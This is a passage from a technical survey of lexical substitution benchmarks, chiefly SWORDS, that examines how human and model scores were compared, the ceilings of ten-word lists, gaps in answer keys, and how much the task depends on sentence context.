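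The table leaves out GPT-3 and Wordtune, so the ranking results compare people with BERT, a model from 2018, and don't show how the largest model of the time would have done.

### How the gap has changed

Much of the ranking gap closed within a year. In 2022, Wada and colleagues raised BERT's GAP from 56.9 to 60.7 by comparing vectors from many of its layers instead of only the last, which Lee and colleagues had used. About 40% of the gap that SWORDS had measured for BERT was therefore due to how researchers used the model. With the newer models XLNet and DeBERTa-V3, the score reached 62.9, leaving a gap of 3.3 points.

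In 2025 Hu and colleagues got 64.4 with DeBERTa-V3 but left out the multiword candidates, so their score may not be quite comparable with the human score of 66.2. The 1.8-point gap is smaller than the change in the second panel's F_a when Lee and colleagues repaired the data. On this evidence, a model released in 2021 ranks the candidates about as well as ten people do.

The generation setting has a longer series of results. Wada, Baldwin and Lau tested GPT-3.5 in *Unsupervised Lexical Simplification with Context Augmentation* (2023), merging its answers to six prompts. They then combined these with a new version of their own system, which also uses other sentences containing the target word. GPT-3.5 is the newest large model whose scores can be compared with the human ones, and it is several generations behind the models of late 2026.

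| Year | System | Lenient F_a | Lenient F_c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Second panel | 48.8 | 77.9 |
| 2021 | Recalled answers | 34.1 | 63.6 |
| 2021 | GPT-3 | 34.6 | 49.0 |
| 2021 | BERT, target visible, reordered | 32.4 | 55.4 |
| 2022 | Wada and colleagues, BERT | 33.2 | 64.1 |
| 2022 | Wada and colleagues, DeBERTa-V3 | 33.6 | 65.8 |
| 2022 | Wada and colleagues, XLNet | 34.4 | 65.3 |
| 2022 | The same XLNet, given the candidates | 35.2 | 72.9 |
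| 2023 | GPT-3.5, six prompts merged | 32.5 | 67.5 |
| 2023 | GPT-3.5 and Wada and colleagues' 2023 system | 33.1 | 69.8 |

The best program's F_c score rose from 55.4 in 2021 to 69.8 in 2023, which narrowed its gap to the second panel from 22.5 points to 8.1. In 2022, XLNet overtook people answering from memory on both F_a and F_c, though by only 0.3 points on F_a.

Wada and colleagues also gave three models the SWORDS candidates to choose from, to match what the judges had done. XLNet's F_c rose from 65.3 to 72.9, and BART and DeBERTa-V3 scored within a point of XLNet. XLNet's gap to the second panel shrank from 12.6 points to 5.0, so more than half of the original gap came from having to generate substitutes itself.

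F_a hardly changed in the same period. XLNet, when given the candidates, scored 35.2, which was 13.6 points below the second panel, and GPT-3.5 scored lower than GPT-3 had. Wada and colleagues took the scores of models given the candidates as a sign of substantial room for improvement. If the scores are taken at face value, models had learned to find words that some people would use but had not improved at finding words that most people would use.

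This reading is hard to reconcile with the GAP scores, which give more credit for putting the most popular words first and show only a small gap between people and models. The length of the lists probably explains the discrepancy. Precision and recall both count the same correct words, so recall divided by precision is the number of words offered for each acceptable word in the key. The second panel offered about 1.25 (54.8/43.9), while a program that always lists ten words offers about three.

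So the second panel's list for F_a must have been short. Lee and colleagues describe it as every word that got at least one vote from the panel. Such a list would nearly always contain at least ten words, which fits the F_c figures but not the F_a figures, unless the 89 targets happened to have more than twice as many acceptable words as the rest of the test items. More likely, the F_a list contained only the words that most of the panel accepted.

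A program that offers three times as many words as are acceptable can't have a precision above about 33%. Even the best possible lists of ten words would have an F_a of about 49 over the whole test set, though such a list would score 57 on a target with exactly four acceptable words. The second panel scored 48.8, so a program that always gives ten words could at best match it.

By the same arithmetic, if XLNet gave ten words for nearly every target, its score of 35.2 means it found about 71% of the acceptable words, with a precision of about 23%. The second panel found 55%, with a precision of 44%. XLNet's lists included more of the words that most people would use, but also many others.

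In 2021, GPT-3 offered about 1.4 judged words for each acceptable one, close to the second panel's 1.25, and was about 14 points behind on both precision and recall, so it was worse at picking the acceptable words. The 2022 gap is also about 14 points, but it mostly reflects the fact that the newer systems keep offering words after the good ones. Knowing how many words to offer is part of the task, since some words have one good substitute and others have eight. But it is a separate skill from knowing which words are best, and these systems weren't designed for it.

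The strict scores, which count all of a model's words, support this account. GPT-3.5 clearly did better than GPT-3 on them, with a strict F_a of 27.2 against 22.7 and a strict F_c of 51.2 against 36.3. Its lenient F_a was lower, at 32.5 against 34.6, probably because lenient scoring left GPT-3 with a short list of words and GPT-3.5 with a full one.

### Comparisons outside SWORDS

Other human comparisons are less direct, but several indicate that it is no longer hard to match people who answer from memory. In the survey by Vladika and colleagues, people picked ConCat in 43.8% of the 1,260 responses, the dropout method in 34.8% and the human answers from CoInCo in 33.0%.

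People's preference for ConCat's answers over the human ones was strongest when they judged single words with the target visible. When they saw sets of three words instead, ConCat's lead shrank to 39.7% against 37.8%. The human answers probably did worse on single words because the word people recall most often tends to be the most obvious one, such as "kid" for "man".

Data for Chinese shows the same difference between recalling substitutes and judging them. In *Chinese Lexical Substitution*, Qiang, Liu and colleagues (2023) built a set of 33,695 targets, using four automatic methods to propose candidates. Three people judged the candidates for each target and could add words of their own. A word entered the key if any of the three accepted it.

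As a check, three new people thought of substitutes from memory for 300 targets, for which the key had 1,254 substitutes. They produced 742, of which 723 were already in the key, so they recalled about 58% of the key's substitutes. A separate annotator accepted about nine in ten of the key's words, so most of the words they missed were good substitutes. In SWORDS, recalled answers similarly included 57.3% of the conceivable words, though that measure expects at most ten words per target.

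The gap between people and models has not been measured in Chinese or Italian. The Chinese check compares people with an answer key produced partly by programs, so it does not score people and a model on the same items. In Wada and colleagues' Italian experiments, the best system's ten suggestions included 52.1% of the answers people had given, by the older "out of ten" score, but there is no second group of Italian speakers to compare it with.

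The closest thing to a human comparison for GPT-4 is *ProLex* (2024), a benchmark for helping language learners choose more advanced words. It took 1,000 target words from learners' essays and had GPT-4 propose substitutes, with five SWORDS items as examples. People then judged whether each substitute suited the sentence. After the researchers removed the rejected substitutes, 680 of the 1,000 targets remained. GPT-4 apparently found no suitable substitute for about a third of the targets, though some of those words may not have had one. Nobody asked people to supply their own substitutes for the same sentences, so we can't tell from this figure whether they would have done better.

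## How much of the gap comes from the way people and models were compared?

A good part of the gap comes from how people and models were compared, though nobody can say exactly how much. The people who produced the human score on SWORDS worked under conditions that no model shared, and most of the differences helped them. The answer key also lacks some good substitutes, which lowers the models' scores but not the second panel's, because the panel could only pick words already in the benchmark.

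### Ten people against one model

Ten people judged each candidate, and their combined votes decided which words went into the human list. Pooling the votes cancels out many of one person's odd choices, which helps the human score. GPT-3 and BERT each gave a single list, so they did not have this advantage.

The SWORDS entry for "straightforward" in "her straightforward honesty" gives a rough idea of how much pooling people's votes raises the score. Eleven candidates won a majority, from "sincere" (80%) to "plainspoken" (60%), and another 28 got between one and five votes out of ten. If a new person accepted each word as often as those votes suggest, such as "sincere" 80% of the time and "guileless" 10%, they would accept about 16 words on average, about seven of them among the eleven acceptable ones. Ignoring the ten-word limit, their F_a would be about 54. If ten such people voted and kept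 only the words that won a majority, they would end up with about 12 words, eight or nine of them acceptable, and an F_a of about 73.

The 19-point difference is only a rough estimate, because real votes are probably not independent and "straightforward" has far more good substitutes than most words. It is still larger than the 14-point gap between the panel and GPT-3 on F_a in 2021.

People can disagree a great deal about a particular replacement. Liu and Henao showed five annotators 25 sentences, each with two replacements for one word, and asked which was better and whether they would make the change at all. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, averaged 0.40 for which replacement was better and only 0.13 for whether to replace the original. In 83% of cases the annotators preferred to leave the sentence alone. An annotator with that preference on the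 SWORDS panel would reject nearly every replacement, and the other nine members would outvote them.

### The ready-made list

The panel chose from about 60 candidates per target, which included every word that could count as right. This also favours people. When Wada and colleagues gave XLNet the same list, its gap on F_c shrank by more than half.

Seeing a list of candidates seems to help people more than it helps models. On F_c, the panel scored 14.3 points higher than the CoInCo workers, who answered from memory, while XLNet gained 7.6 points from seeing the candidates. On F_a, the difference was 14.7 points for people and 0.8 for XLNet. These figures probably overstate the list's effect on people, because CoInCo used six workers per target instead of ten and asked them a different question.

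People fail to think of many words that they would accept if someone suggested them. Qiang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *New Evaluation Paradigm for Lexical Simplification*, had people judge ready-made suggestions for replacing hard words with easier ones, and built an answer key from the judgments. The key had 828 substitutes for 150 test items, and a new annotator accepted 94% of them. Two other people, working from memory on the same items, came up with 342 substitutes between them. These included 325 of the 828 in the key, or about 39%.

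### Similar judges and a small sample

The panel resembled the people whose votes it had to match, which again favours the humans. Lee and colleagues hired through one website, accepting only workers in the United States with more than 10,000 approved tasks and an approval rate above 98%, and gave them a page of instructions with nine worked examples. They describe only one set of rules, which presumably applied to the panel too.

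Similar people reading the same instructions are likely to make the same mistakes. Six of ten judges accepted "range" for "zone" in "free zone", and a second group from the same website might well accept it too and get credit for it. A model that never produces "range" loses recall. GPT-3 could learn some of the judges' habits from the dozen answer lists in its prompt, but BERT had neither the lists nor the instructions.

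Some conditions favoured the models. The workers earned ten cents for a batch of up to 12 words, which Lee and colleagues expected to take about 25 seconds, so the panel's votes are quick judgements. The panel's ranking comes from votes out of ten, not from people ranking the words directly. This leaves many ties, and breaking a tie the wrong way lowers GAP. The models also had more chances to do well. Lee and colleagues picked GPT-3's settings from 18 combinations, and the comparison with people uses the best of the eleven models that Wada and colleagues tried.

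The panel covered 89 of the 762 test items, while the models were scored on all 762. This favours neither side but makes the human score uncertain, and Lee and colleagues give no margin of error. The panel found 54.8% of the words it could have found. With about four acceptable words per target, the 89 targets have about 350 in total, so chance alone could move that figure by at least five points either way, and by more if the panel tended to find most of the words for some sentences and few for others.

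An error of this size can't explain a 14-point gap in F_a, but it might explain the gap in the ranking setting, where the panel's GAP was 66.2 and the best models in 2022 reached 62.9. If GAP typically varies by 15 points between targets, which is only a guess, the margin of error on the panel's score is about three points. Scoring the models on the same 89 targets would make the comparison more precise, because an unusually easy set would then raise both scores.

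### The ceiling on a ten-word list

A program that always lists ten words can't get a high F_a on a target with few good substitutes. Suppose a target has n acceptable substitutes, where n is at most ten, and the program finds all of them. Its precision is n/10 and its recall is 1, so

F_a = 2n / (n + 10)

| Acceptable substitutes | Highest F_a for a ten-word list |
|---|---|
| 1 | 18 |
| 2 | 33 |
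| 4 | 57 |
| 6 | 75 |
| 8 | 89 |
| 10 | 100 |

For the whole test set, with about 3.3 acceptable words to find for every ten listed, the ceiling is the 49 given earlier.

The maximum of 49 applies only to systems that fill all ten places, and the panel probably listed only about four words, so its 48.8 is not a near-perfect score. Lee and colleagues note that an oracle, an imaginary program that gives the right answers, would score 100. A fair comparison therefore sets XLNet's 35.2 against a maximum of 49 and the panel's 48.8 against a maximum of 100.

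When XLNet could see the candidates, it found about 2.3 of the 3.3 acceptable words in ten attempts, while the panel found about 1.8 in four. To match the panel, XLNet would need about 1.8 of its 2.3 correct words in the first four places. Cutting its list to four would lower its F_a to about 26 if the correct words were spread evenly through the list, and raise it to about 63 if they all came first. The published scores don't show where the correct words fall, but XLNet's GAP of 62.9 suggests that its better words are mostly near the top.

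F_c hardly has this problem, because most targets have at least ten conceivable words. About 9.6 conceivable words can be found for every ten listed, so the same formula gives a ceiling of about 98. The fairest figure available is therefore the 5.0-point gap on F_c between the panel and XLNet when both choose from the same candidates. That gap still includes the benefits of pooling ten people and of using similar judges, and either could plausibly account for all of it.

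### Good answers that count as wrong

Models lose points for some good substitutes that are missing from the answer key, such as GPT-3's "precinct" for "zone" and PromptSub's "sound" for "voice". Shi and colleagues point out that the key for the "voice" sentence includes "talk" and "utterance", which are arguably worse than "sound".

The older CoInCo key has more obvious omissions. For "atomic" in a sentence about dropping an atomic bomb, it lists "nucleus", "molecule" and "ion" but not "nuclear", the first word most people would think of. The paraphrasing system ParaLS suggested "nuclear" and got no credit. It also got no credit for suggesting "cipher" for "code" in a sentence where someone pulled out a secret code. Qiang and colleagues, who built ParaLS, conclude that its true performance is better than its scores. They chose and judged these examples themselves, but "nuclear" is clearly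 a good substitute.

SWORDS has fewer gaps of this kind because its key includes thesaurus entries, but the remaining gaps could still matter. Nobody had judged about half of GPT-3's words, so the share that is conceivable depends on how those words are scored. It is 39.2% under strict scoring, which is right only if all the unjudged words are bad, and 76.0% under lenient scoring, which is right only if they are as good as the judged ones. The panel's share is 76.7%.

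The SWORDS data allows a rough estimate of the real gap. Based on Lee and colleagues' counts, about 65% of the candidates that came only from the CoInCo workers were conceivable and 21% were acceptable, compared with 30% and 3% of those that came only from the thesaurus. If GPT-3's unjudged words were as good as the ones that only the workers supplied, about 71% of all its words would be conceivable, six points below the panel. This estimate is probably too high, because the CoInCo workers had already supplied many of the more obvious words that the thesaurus lacks.

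However, the difference between the strict and lenient scores is only a rough measure of the missing words. DeBERTa-V3's F_c is 26 points higher under lenient scoring and GPT-3's is 13 points higher, but lenient scoring favours long lists like DeBERTa-V3's, and much of that model's gain comes from information the scorer supplies about which words are allowed. DeBERTa-V3 therefore doesn't necessarily offer twice as many good words that the key lacks. Adding the missing good words to the key would also change recall, since every system, and the panel, would then have more words to find. To settle the matter, people would have to judge the words that the models offered.

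### Asking people about the models' own words

In 2025, Vladika et al. asked 21 colleagues to choose between the top answers from CoInCo, ConCat and the 2019 dropout method. The 60 questions came in four groups of 15, covering single words and sets of three, each with the target word visible and then hidden. ConCat came first in three groups, and CoInCo's human answers came first in the fourth, where people chose a single word without seeing the target.

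On CoInCo, ConCat's first suggestion was in the key for only 34.7% of targets, but people who could see the target chose ConCat's single word more than twice as often as the key's top answer. In the 2007 contest, by contrast, the judges had clearly preferred people's answers to the programs'.

For "It hissed thoughtfully", CoInCo's top answers were "buzz", "hoot" and "say", and ConCat's were "whisper", "say" and "mutter". About 86% of respondents preferred ConCat's set, which is understandable. In a sentence about how many warrants and options are "exercised", about 91% preferred ConCat's "execute" to the key's "use". This preference is more doubtful, because exercising an option means using the right it gives, and "use" is closer to that. Respondents may have chosen "execute" because it sounded more like finance.

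These results don't show that ConCat matches people at the task. Respondents chose the option they preferred and did not judge whether any of the options kept the meaning. The comparison would also have been much harder for ConCat to win if it had used the words that the SWORDS judges rated highest instead of the ones people recalled most often for CoInCo.

Results on related rewriting tasks are similar. For *Evaluation Metrics in the Era of GPT-4*, Sottana, Liang and colleagues (2023) hired three reviewers with English degrees and showed them 100 examples each of summarisation, simplification and grammar correction. For every example, the reviewers rated the outputs of three models and the reference text, which automatic scores treat as the correct answer. The researchers then ranked the four from best (1) to worst (4) for each reviewer and averaged the ranks.

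In summarisation, all three reviewers ranked the reference text last on every criterion. In simplification, it came last on fluency and on keeping the meaning, and tied for last on simplicity. ChatGPT did best on most of these criteria, although it had the lowest automatic score of the three models on both tasks. In grammar correction, the reference text usually came second to last, and ChatGPT fixed the most errors but tended to change text that was already correct.

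These results apply more to CoInCo than to SWORDS. The three data sets that Sottana and colleagues used have one reference text per example, and a good answer that differs from it scores badly. SWORDS has a list of words with votes, and its human score comes from people judging those words. A reference text that reviewers dislike is more like the top CoInCo answer in the ConCat survey than like anything in SWORDS. Sottana and colleagues acknowledge that their study is small. Its reviewers agreed closely, but on rankings averaged over 100 examples, which hides most disagreement about individual examples.

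### When models supply the candidates

Another way to avoid missing good answers is to build the answer key from the models' own suggestions. Qiang and colleagues did this for their 2023 Chinese data set, CHNLS. A dictionary of synonyms, a set of word vectors, a Chinese BERT and a paraphraser each suggested 15 words for a target, and an ensemble picked the 15 words with the most votes across the four lists. The people who judged these words were paid extra for adding new ones.

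The problem comes when Qiang and colleagues use this key to score the same four systems and their ensemble. Every word that the ensemble suggests has already gone before the judges. A word from any other system counts only if it was also among the 15 or if one of the annotators happened to add it. ChatGPT and ChatGLM, a Chinese chat model, were not in the pool, and they scored badly. These are the results for news text:

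| System | Helped supply the candidates | First suggestion in the key (%) | "Out of ten" score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | yes | 84.9 | 77.2 |
| BERT | yes | 80.9 | 62.1 |
| Paraphraser | yes | 79.5 | 66.3 |
| Dictionary | yes | 65.9 | 37.3 |
| ChatGPT | no | 62.0 | 36.6 |
| Word vectors | yes | 55.8 | 45.5 |
| ChatGLM | no | 48.1 | 33.8 |

A dictionary that ignores the sentence when proposing words did slightly better than ChatGPT here. ChatGPT may have been poor at the task, or it may have offered good words that none of the four systems had proposed, and the scores don't show which. In the researchers' own check, the answer key contained nearly all the words that people recalled. But people tend to recall common words, which the four systems would also find easily, so the check is weak evidence about rarer ones.

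CHNLS has no human score to compare with the models, so this bias doesn't affect the gap on SWORDS. But the bias does show that whoever supplies the candidates has an advantage. The SWORDS candidates came from people and a thesaurus, and Lee and colleagues accept that this favours both over any model.

The 2025 simplification key has the same bias and adds another. Its candidates came from a BERT-based system, GPT-3.5 and Google's Gemini 1.0. While judging each word, the annotators could see two verdicts from GPT-3.5 and two from Gemini on whether it was suitable. When all four verdicts agreed, the annotators' final decision matched them at least 90% of the time. Qiang and colleagues take this as evidence that the verdicts were useful, but the annotators may simply have followed them. In that case, the key partly records which words GPT-3.5 and Gemini would accept, and a model that makes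 similar judgments would score well on it.

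## Does the test require understanding the sentence, or only knowing synonyms?

If the best substitutes for a word were much the same in every sentence, a program could do well at lexical substitution just by knowing many synonyms. Its score would then mostly measure its vocabulary rather than its understanding of the sentence.

### What a thesaurus gets wrong

Whether a synonym is a good substitute depends on the sentence. A thesaurus lists "easy" and "elementary" under "straightforward", but none of the SWORDS judges would use either in "her straightforward honesty", because they belong to another sense of the word. Even among synonyms with the right sense, some fit better than others. The thesaurus also lists "guileless", which means roughly the right thing, but only one judge in ten would use it, compared with seven in ten for "frank".

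Near-synonyms such as "frank" and "guileless" can replace each other in some sentences but not all, and they often differ in tone or scope. Wada and colleagues give the example of "the most infamous of the charges" against Ratko Mladic, which concerns the Srebrenica massacre. Their vector method suggested "notorious" first, but also "famed" and "renowned", and calling the charge renowned would be grotesque. Lee and colleagues describe SWORDS as a collection of judgements on when near-synonyms can replace each other.

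Lexical substitution differs from an older task in which a program sees a sentence with one word missing and has to pick the missing word from a set of near-synonyms. In the older task the program has only the sentence to go on, while in lexical substitution it also has the target word, so it can get many answers right from that word alone.

Knowing synonyms alone doesn't seem to be enough to score well on SWORDS. BERT raised a thesaurus's F_a from 12.0 to 25.6 only by reordering the thesaurus's words to suit the sentence. The first word listed was the judges' favourite for 7.9% of targets before reordering and 18.8% after.

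But the default order is a poor approximation of how someone who knows synonyms well would rank them. Lee and colleagues listed the entries one sense after another, so if the sentence used the second sense, the first ten words could all be wrong. The entries they print for "straightforward" are in alphabetical order, starting with "aboveboard", "apparent" and "barefaced". If the thesaurus orders each sense that way, the first ten words are close to a random draw.

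A program could beat 12.0 without reading the sentence if it knew which synonyms are common and close in meaning. In the ranking setting, GloVe, which ignores the sentence, got about 70% of BERT's gain over chance, and part of the rest may come from BERT being the better model. Lee and colleagues did not reorder the thesaurus with GloVe, so it is unclear how much of the rise from 12.0 to 25.6 required the sentence.

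### GPT-3.5 without the sentence

In 2023, Wada and colleagues tested a large model without giving it the sentence. They used 373 English sentences for lexical simplification, a task in which the substitute must also be easier to understand than the target word.

Their prompts came from *UniHD at TSAR-2022 Shared Task* (Aumiller and Gertz, 2023). Aumiller and Gertz had won the English part of a contest on the same data by merging the lists of words GPT-3.5 gave in answer to six prompts. A word earned 5 points for coming first in a list, 4.5 for second, and so on down to 0.5 for tenth. Four of the prompts included the sentence and two gave only the target word, so even the "with sentence" version got a third of its lists from the word alone.

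For the no-sentence version, Wada and colleagues print a prompt that shows ten easier words for "compulsory" as an example and then asks for ten easier words for the target. They don't list all the prompts behind the merged no-sentence result. They report how often the model's first choice was anywhere in the answer key, and how often it was the key's most popular answer:

| Language and prompting | In the key, with sentence (%) | In the key, without (%) | Most popular answer, with sentence (%) | Most popular answer, without (%) |
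|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, one prompt | 82.8 | 83.9 | 52.3 | 46.6 |
| English, merged prompts | 87.4 | 82.6 | 54.7 | 46.1 |
| Portuguese, one prompt | 79.4 | 78.6 | 46.5 | 44.1 |
| Portuguese, merged prompts | 85.8 | 84.5 | 48.7 | 49.5 |
| Spanish, one prompt | 64.4 | 74.7 | 33.4 | 40.2 |
| Spanish, merged prompts | 76.4 | 76.1 | 39.9 | 42.4 |

Out of 373 sentences, GPT-3.5 with one English prompt got four more right when it could not see the sentences than when it could. With merged prompts, it got 18 fewer right without them. Wada and colleagues concluded that the model had memorised lists of synonyms and that most of the items depend little on context. They also think most of the target words are used in their most common sense, in which case a good list of synonyms for the word alone will usually be enough.

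The English figures for the most popular answer support this conclusion less. Without the sentence, the merged prompts found that answer for about 32 fewer sentences, a drop of 8.6 points. An answer key can be long (the one for "elite" in "the ruling elite" has 15 entries), so a first choice can be in the key without being the most popular answer. In English, the sentence seems to help more with finding the best word than with finding a passable one. The Portuguese and Spanish results do not show this pattern for the merged prompts.

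With a single prompt, the model did ten points better in Spanish without the sentence than with it. Seeing the sentence shouldn't make replacing a word in it that much harder, so formatting is a likelier cause. With the sentence, only 78.0% of the Spanish items had any right answer among the model's ten words, against 89.9% without it. Aumiller and Gertz found that an earlier version of GPT-3.5 sometimes answered in English when the Spanish word was rare, and that their clean-up step could remove nearly everything a single prompt produced. The single-prompt comparisons therefore partly measure how often the model gave a usable list.

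The answer key may also explain why the sentence mattered so little. In their appendix, Wada and colleagues discuss a sentence about a Taliban attack "in defiance of calls" from President Obama. The key accepts "resistance" and "rebellion" as substitutes for "defiance", though "in rebellion of calls" is not natural English. They suspect that annotators sometimes forgot the sentence and judged how similar the two words were. A model that ignores the sentence loses very little on items annotated this way. They ask for more items that depend on context, and for a decision on whether annotators should judge similarity between words or acceptability in the sentence.

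### How much of this applies to SWORDS?

The finding probably applies to SWORDS only in part, because the target words are different. In simplification, the targets are hard words, which tend to be rare and have few senses. Aumiller and Gertz noticed that a synonym list is enough to replace "compulsory", while replacing "disguised" with "dressed" requires reading the sentence, which is about attackers disguised in burqas. The SWORDS targets are random words from news and fiction, many of them common, like "form" and "service".

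GPT-3.5 did make mistakes on SWORDS that a reader of the sentence would avoid. For "service" in "launched a diaper service", it suggested "assistance", "support", "aid" and "help". For "form" in "his face is his form of vanity", its first suggestions were "shape", "figure" and "structure". Wada and colleagues' method gave "business" and "type", respectively. They again merged six GPT-3.5 outputs, and if they kept the same mix of prompts, two of the six came from prompts that left out the passage. When they tried the ChatGPT website instead, the answers varied between attempts and sometimes included "business".

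The wrong-sense candidates in SWORDS help prevent guessing mainly in the ranking setting, where a program has to rank them below the right words. In the generation setting, the program never sees them, and strict scoring counts a wrong-sense word as wrong whether or not anyone judged it. They do make a difference under lenient scoring, which would drop those words from the program's answers if nobody had judged them.

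A program that always assumes a word's most common sense will also avoid most of the distractors without reading the rest of the passage. It fails only when the passage uses a less common sense, which doesn't happen often in ordinary text.

Lee and colleagues write that the SWORDS judges usually didn't need the two extra sentences in each passage. Vladika and colleagues doubt that the answer key of any of the three English test sets goes beyond synonyms to words that suit the context. In one of their examples, "Tara fumed", the key's 27 words include "digest" and "plan" but not "complain".

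Vladika and colleagues also put the SWORDS answers into the passages and measured GPT-2's perplexity, which is higher when the model gives a text a lower probability. Perplexity was 66.8 for the original passages, 74.7 with words from their own system, ConCat, and 83.1 with the SWORDS answers. This is weak evidence that people's answers fit badly. The comparison included every word with at least one vote, and SWORDS gives substitutes in dictionary form, which makes many sentences ungrammatical. ConCat's words also come from a model that, like GPT-2, learned to predict probable words, which could lower their perplexity.

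Wada and colleagues did not try their no-sentence prompts on SWORDS. The experiment would need only one model and one form of prompt, run once with the passage and once with just the target word and its part of speech. The drop in F_a would measure how much the passage contributes to the score, and a small drop would mean that SWORDS mostly measures that model's vocabulary.

A large drop would be harder to interpret, because the model might need the passage only to choose the target's sense, and a single neighbouring word such as "diaper" is often enough for that. A third run with only two or three words on either side of the target would help distinguish this from closer reading. People could also judge the candidates for the bare words, which would show how much their votes depend on the passage.

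### Could newer models have seen the answers?

Lee and colleagues put SWORDS on the web in 2021, together with software that includes the older test sets in the same format. BERT and GPT-3 are older than SWORDS, so they cannot have learned the judges' votes in pretraining. Any model trained on later web text could have learned them, and might then reproduce the answer key without knowing much about the sentence or the synonyms.

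GPT-3.5 probably had not memorised the answer key. Its strict F_a was far below what a model reproducing the key would get, and its answers for "diaper service" look like substitutes for the target word on its own, without the sentence. Memorisation can't be ruled out in the same way for the models of 2026, because they have no published SWORDS scores comparable with the human ones.

A milder form of data leakage is almost certain, because the thesaurus behind SWORDS is also the basis of thesaurus.com, and a model trained on web pages has very likely seen many of its entries. Many of the acceptable substitutes came from the thesaurus alone. Vocabulary is a legitimate part of the task, but having seen these entries makes the model more likely to offer words that the judges saw, which helps under strict scoring.

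One way to test for memorization would be to have people judge substitutes for the same target words in sentences written this year. If a model did much worse on these than on the old sentences, it probably relied on memory for the old ones. The new sentences would have to be about as hard as the old ones, which could be checked with the second panel's method.

### Substitution as mutual entailment

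Whether the test requires understanding also depends on which answers count as right. Omarov and Kondrak, who found nine errors in their sample of 50 acceptable SWORDS substitutes, define a substitute by entailment. One sentence entails another if a person who reads the first would infer that the second is most likely true. Let C_t be the sentence with the target word t, and C_w the same sentence with w in its place. Then w is a substitute for t if and only if

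C_t ⊨ C_w and C_w ⊨ C_t

where ⊨ means "entails". "I own a car" entails "I own a vehicle", but not the other way round, so "vehicle" fails here. It can pass in a sentence that makes it clear that the vehicle is a car.

The definition admits every word that expresses the same concept as the target in that sentence, and some words that don't. One SWORDS passage mentions hospitals built for "an expected invasion of Japan", and its key includes "planned" as a substitute for "expected". A rule of "same meaning" would exclude "planned", because expecting something is different from planning it. But the passage is about American preparations in the Second World War, and the Americans both expected and planned the invasion, so the original sentence and the one with "planned" imply each other. The definition also accepts "proceed" for "walk" in "Please, walk this way", and "scalp" for "head" in a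 question about why someone's head is shaved.

It rejects substitutes that work in only one direction, such as "icy" for "cold" and "large church" for "cathedral". A cold gust need not be icy, and not every large church is a cathedral. More than half of the SWORDS judges had accepted both substitutes.

Six of the 41 substitutes that pass the entailment test depend on the situation in the sentence, and a couple of those also depend on history. A thesaurus can't supply that information. The other 35 express the same concept as the target, so a good dictionary and the right sense are enough to find them. If this small sample is typical, a program needs to do little more than pick the right sense to find most of the valid answers in SWORDS.

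Omarov and Kondrak also tested whether information about the sense helps. A disambiguation program estimated how probable each WordNet sense of the target word was, and they put that sense's definition and synonyms in brackets after the word. They then added up the results over all the senses:

P(w | C_t) = Σ_s P(w | C_t, s) · P(s | C_t)

Here s is a sense of the target word. Omarov and Kondrak's method raised the strict F_a of Arefyev and colleagues' XLNet system on SWORDS from 19.4 to 21.5, or to 21.2 when it used only the most probable sense. Wada and colleagues' stronger method gained only 0.2 in F_a, though its F_c rose from 39.9 to 42.5. Knowing the sense therefore helps a little, but Omarov and Kondrak didn't try definitions of the wrong sense, so the extra synonyms may account for some of the gain.

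Entailment concerns only whether sentences are true, so it ignores tone and which words usually go together. It would allow "powerful tea" as a replacement for "strong tea". In the sample, Omarov and Kondrak count "intermittent" as fully preserving the meaning of "occasional" in the phrase "and the occasional elf". Most of the SWORDS judges also accepted the substitute, although "the intermittent elf" is unidiomatic. So neither this definition nor the SWORDS key reliably captures the differences between near-synonyms that make the task look like a test of understanding.

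The definition also leaves room for disagreement. Omarov and Kondrak accept "mention" as a substitute for "said" after "Excuse me", but reject "declare" as a substitute for "said" after "It's a long way to anywhere worth going". Many readers would make the opposite choice in both cases.

### Do newer models go by meaning or by wording?

Recent models can often work out a word's sense from its sentence, whether or not SWORDS requires it. According to *Technical Manual for a Toolkit for Measuring Contextual Individuation* (2026), a 2025 study by Meconi and colleagues found that leading models match specialised word sense disambiguation systems. *Inspicio* (2026) describes the same study more cautiously, reporting that top models such as GPT-4o approach the specialised systems but still trail expert annotators. Both mention that models still have trouble with rare senses.

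*Modal Sense Disambiguation in Language Models* (2026) tests models on "may" and "must", which can express permission and obligation ("you may leave") or likelihood ("it may rain"). Larger models told these senses apart much better when they had more of the conversation. Without a helpful context, those trained on general text tended to choose the more common sense. The same strategy would let a model do well on a substitution test without reading closely, and in both tasks it fails on items where the word has an uncommon sense.

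Many substitution systems rank candidates by comparing vectors, but these comparisons can reflect shared words more than shared meaning. Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, gave models sets of three sentences: an original, a paraphrase in different words, and a sentence that reused most of the original's words but changed the meaning. A model passed if its vectors for the original and the paraphrase were closer to each other than either was to the third sentence's vector. Models often failed, whichever layer the vectors came from. Even models trained to measure similarity did badly when the change affected only an attribute, such as colour or size, or the relation between two things.

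Replacing "dry" with "wet" is a change of this kind, since it reverses one attribute and leaves every other word the same. This may help explain why BERT-style systems keep suggesting opposites. The connection is weak, because Rizwan and colleagues compared one vector per sentence, mostly from causal models, while the substitution systems compare vectors word by word.

In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) tried to separate meaning from familiar wording. They described invented languages whose rules go against ordinary usage and asked five model set-ups, including GPT-4o, to follow the rules without examples. On every rule at least one model clearly succeeded, and on most rules most models did. A model that only repeated common word patterns would have broken the rules. Still, the output stayed close to ordinary-sounding text. The experiment shows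 only that models can follow meaning when it conflicts with common usage, and doesn't measure how often they do so when choosing a word.

The same design would suit lexical substitution. For many SWORDS targets, a model that understands the passage and one that only knows synonyms would give the same answer, so those items can't be used to distinguish the two. Researchers could find the useful items by asking a model for substitutes for each target word without its passage, then keeping the targets where none of the judges would use the model's first choice.

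## What can a gap, or its disappearance, show about a model's understanding?

Lee and colleagues suggested lexical substitution as a test of language understanding because people beat every system they tried. It is easy to go one step further and conclude that the models of 2021 did not fully understand language. Written out, that argument runs:

1. People score higher than the model on SWORDS.
2. The score measures how well someone replaces words in context.
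3. Replacing words in context is part of understanding language.
4. So the model lacks some of the understanding that people have.

Lee and colleagues never make the fourth claim, and the three that lead to it all need qualifying.

### From a lower score to a lack of understanding

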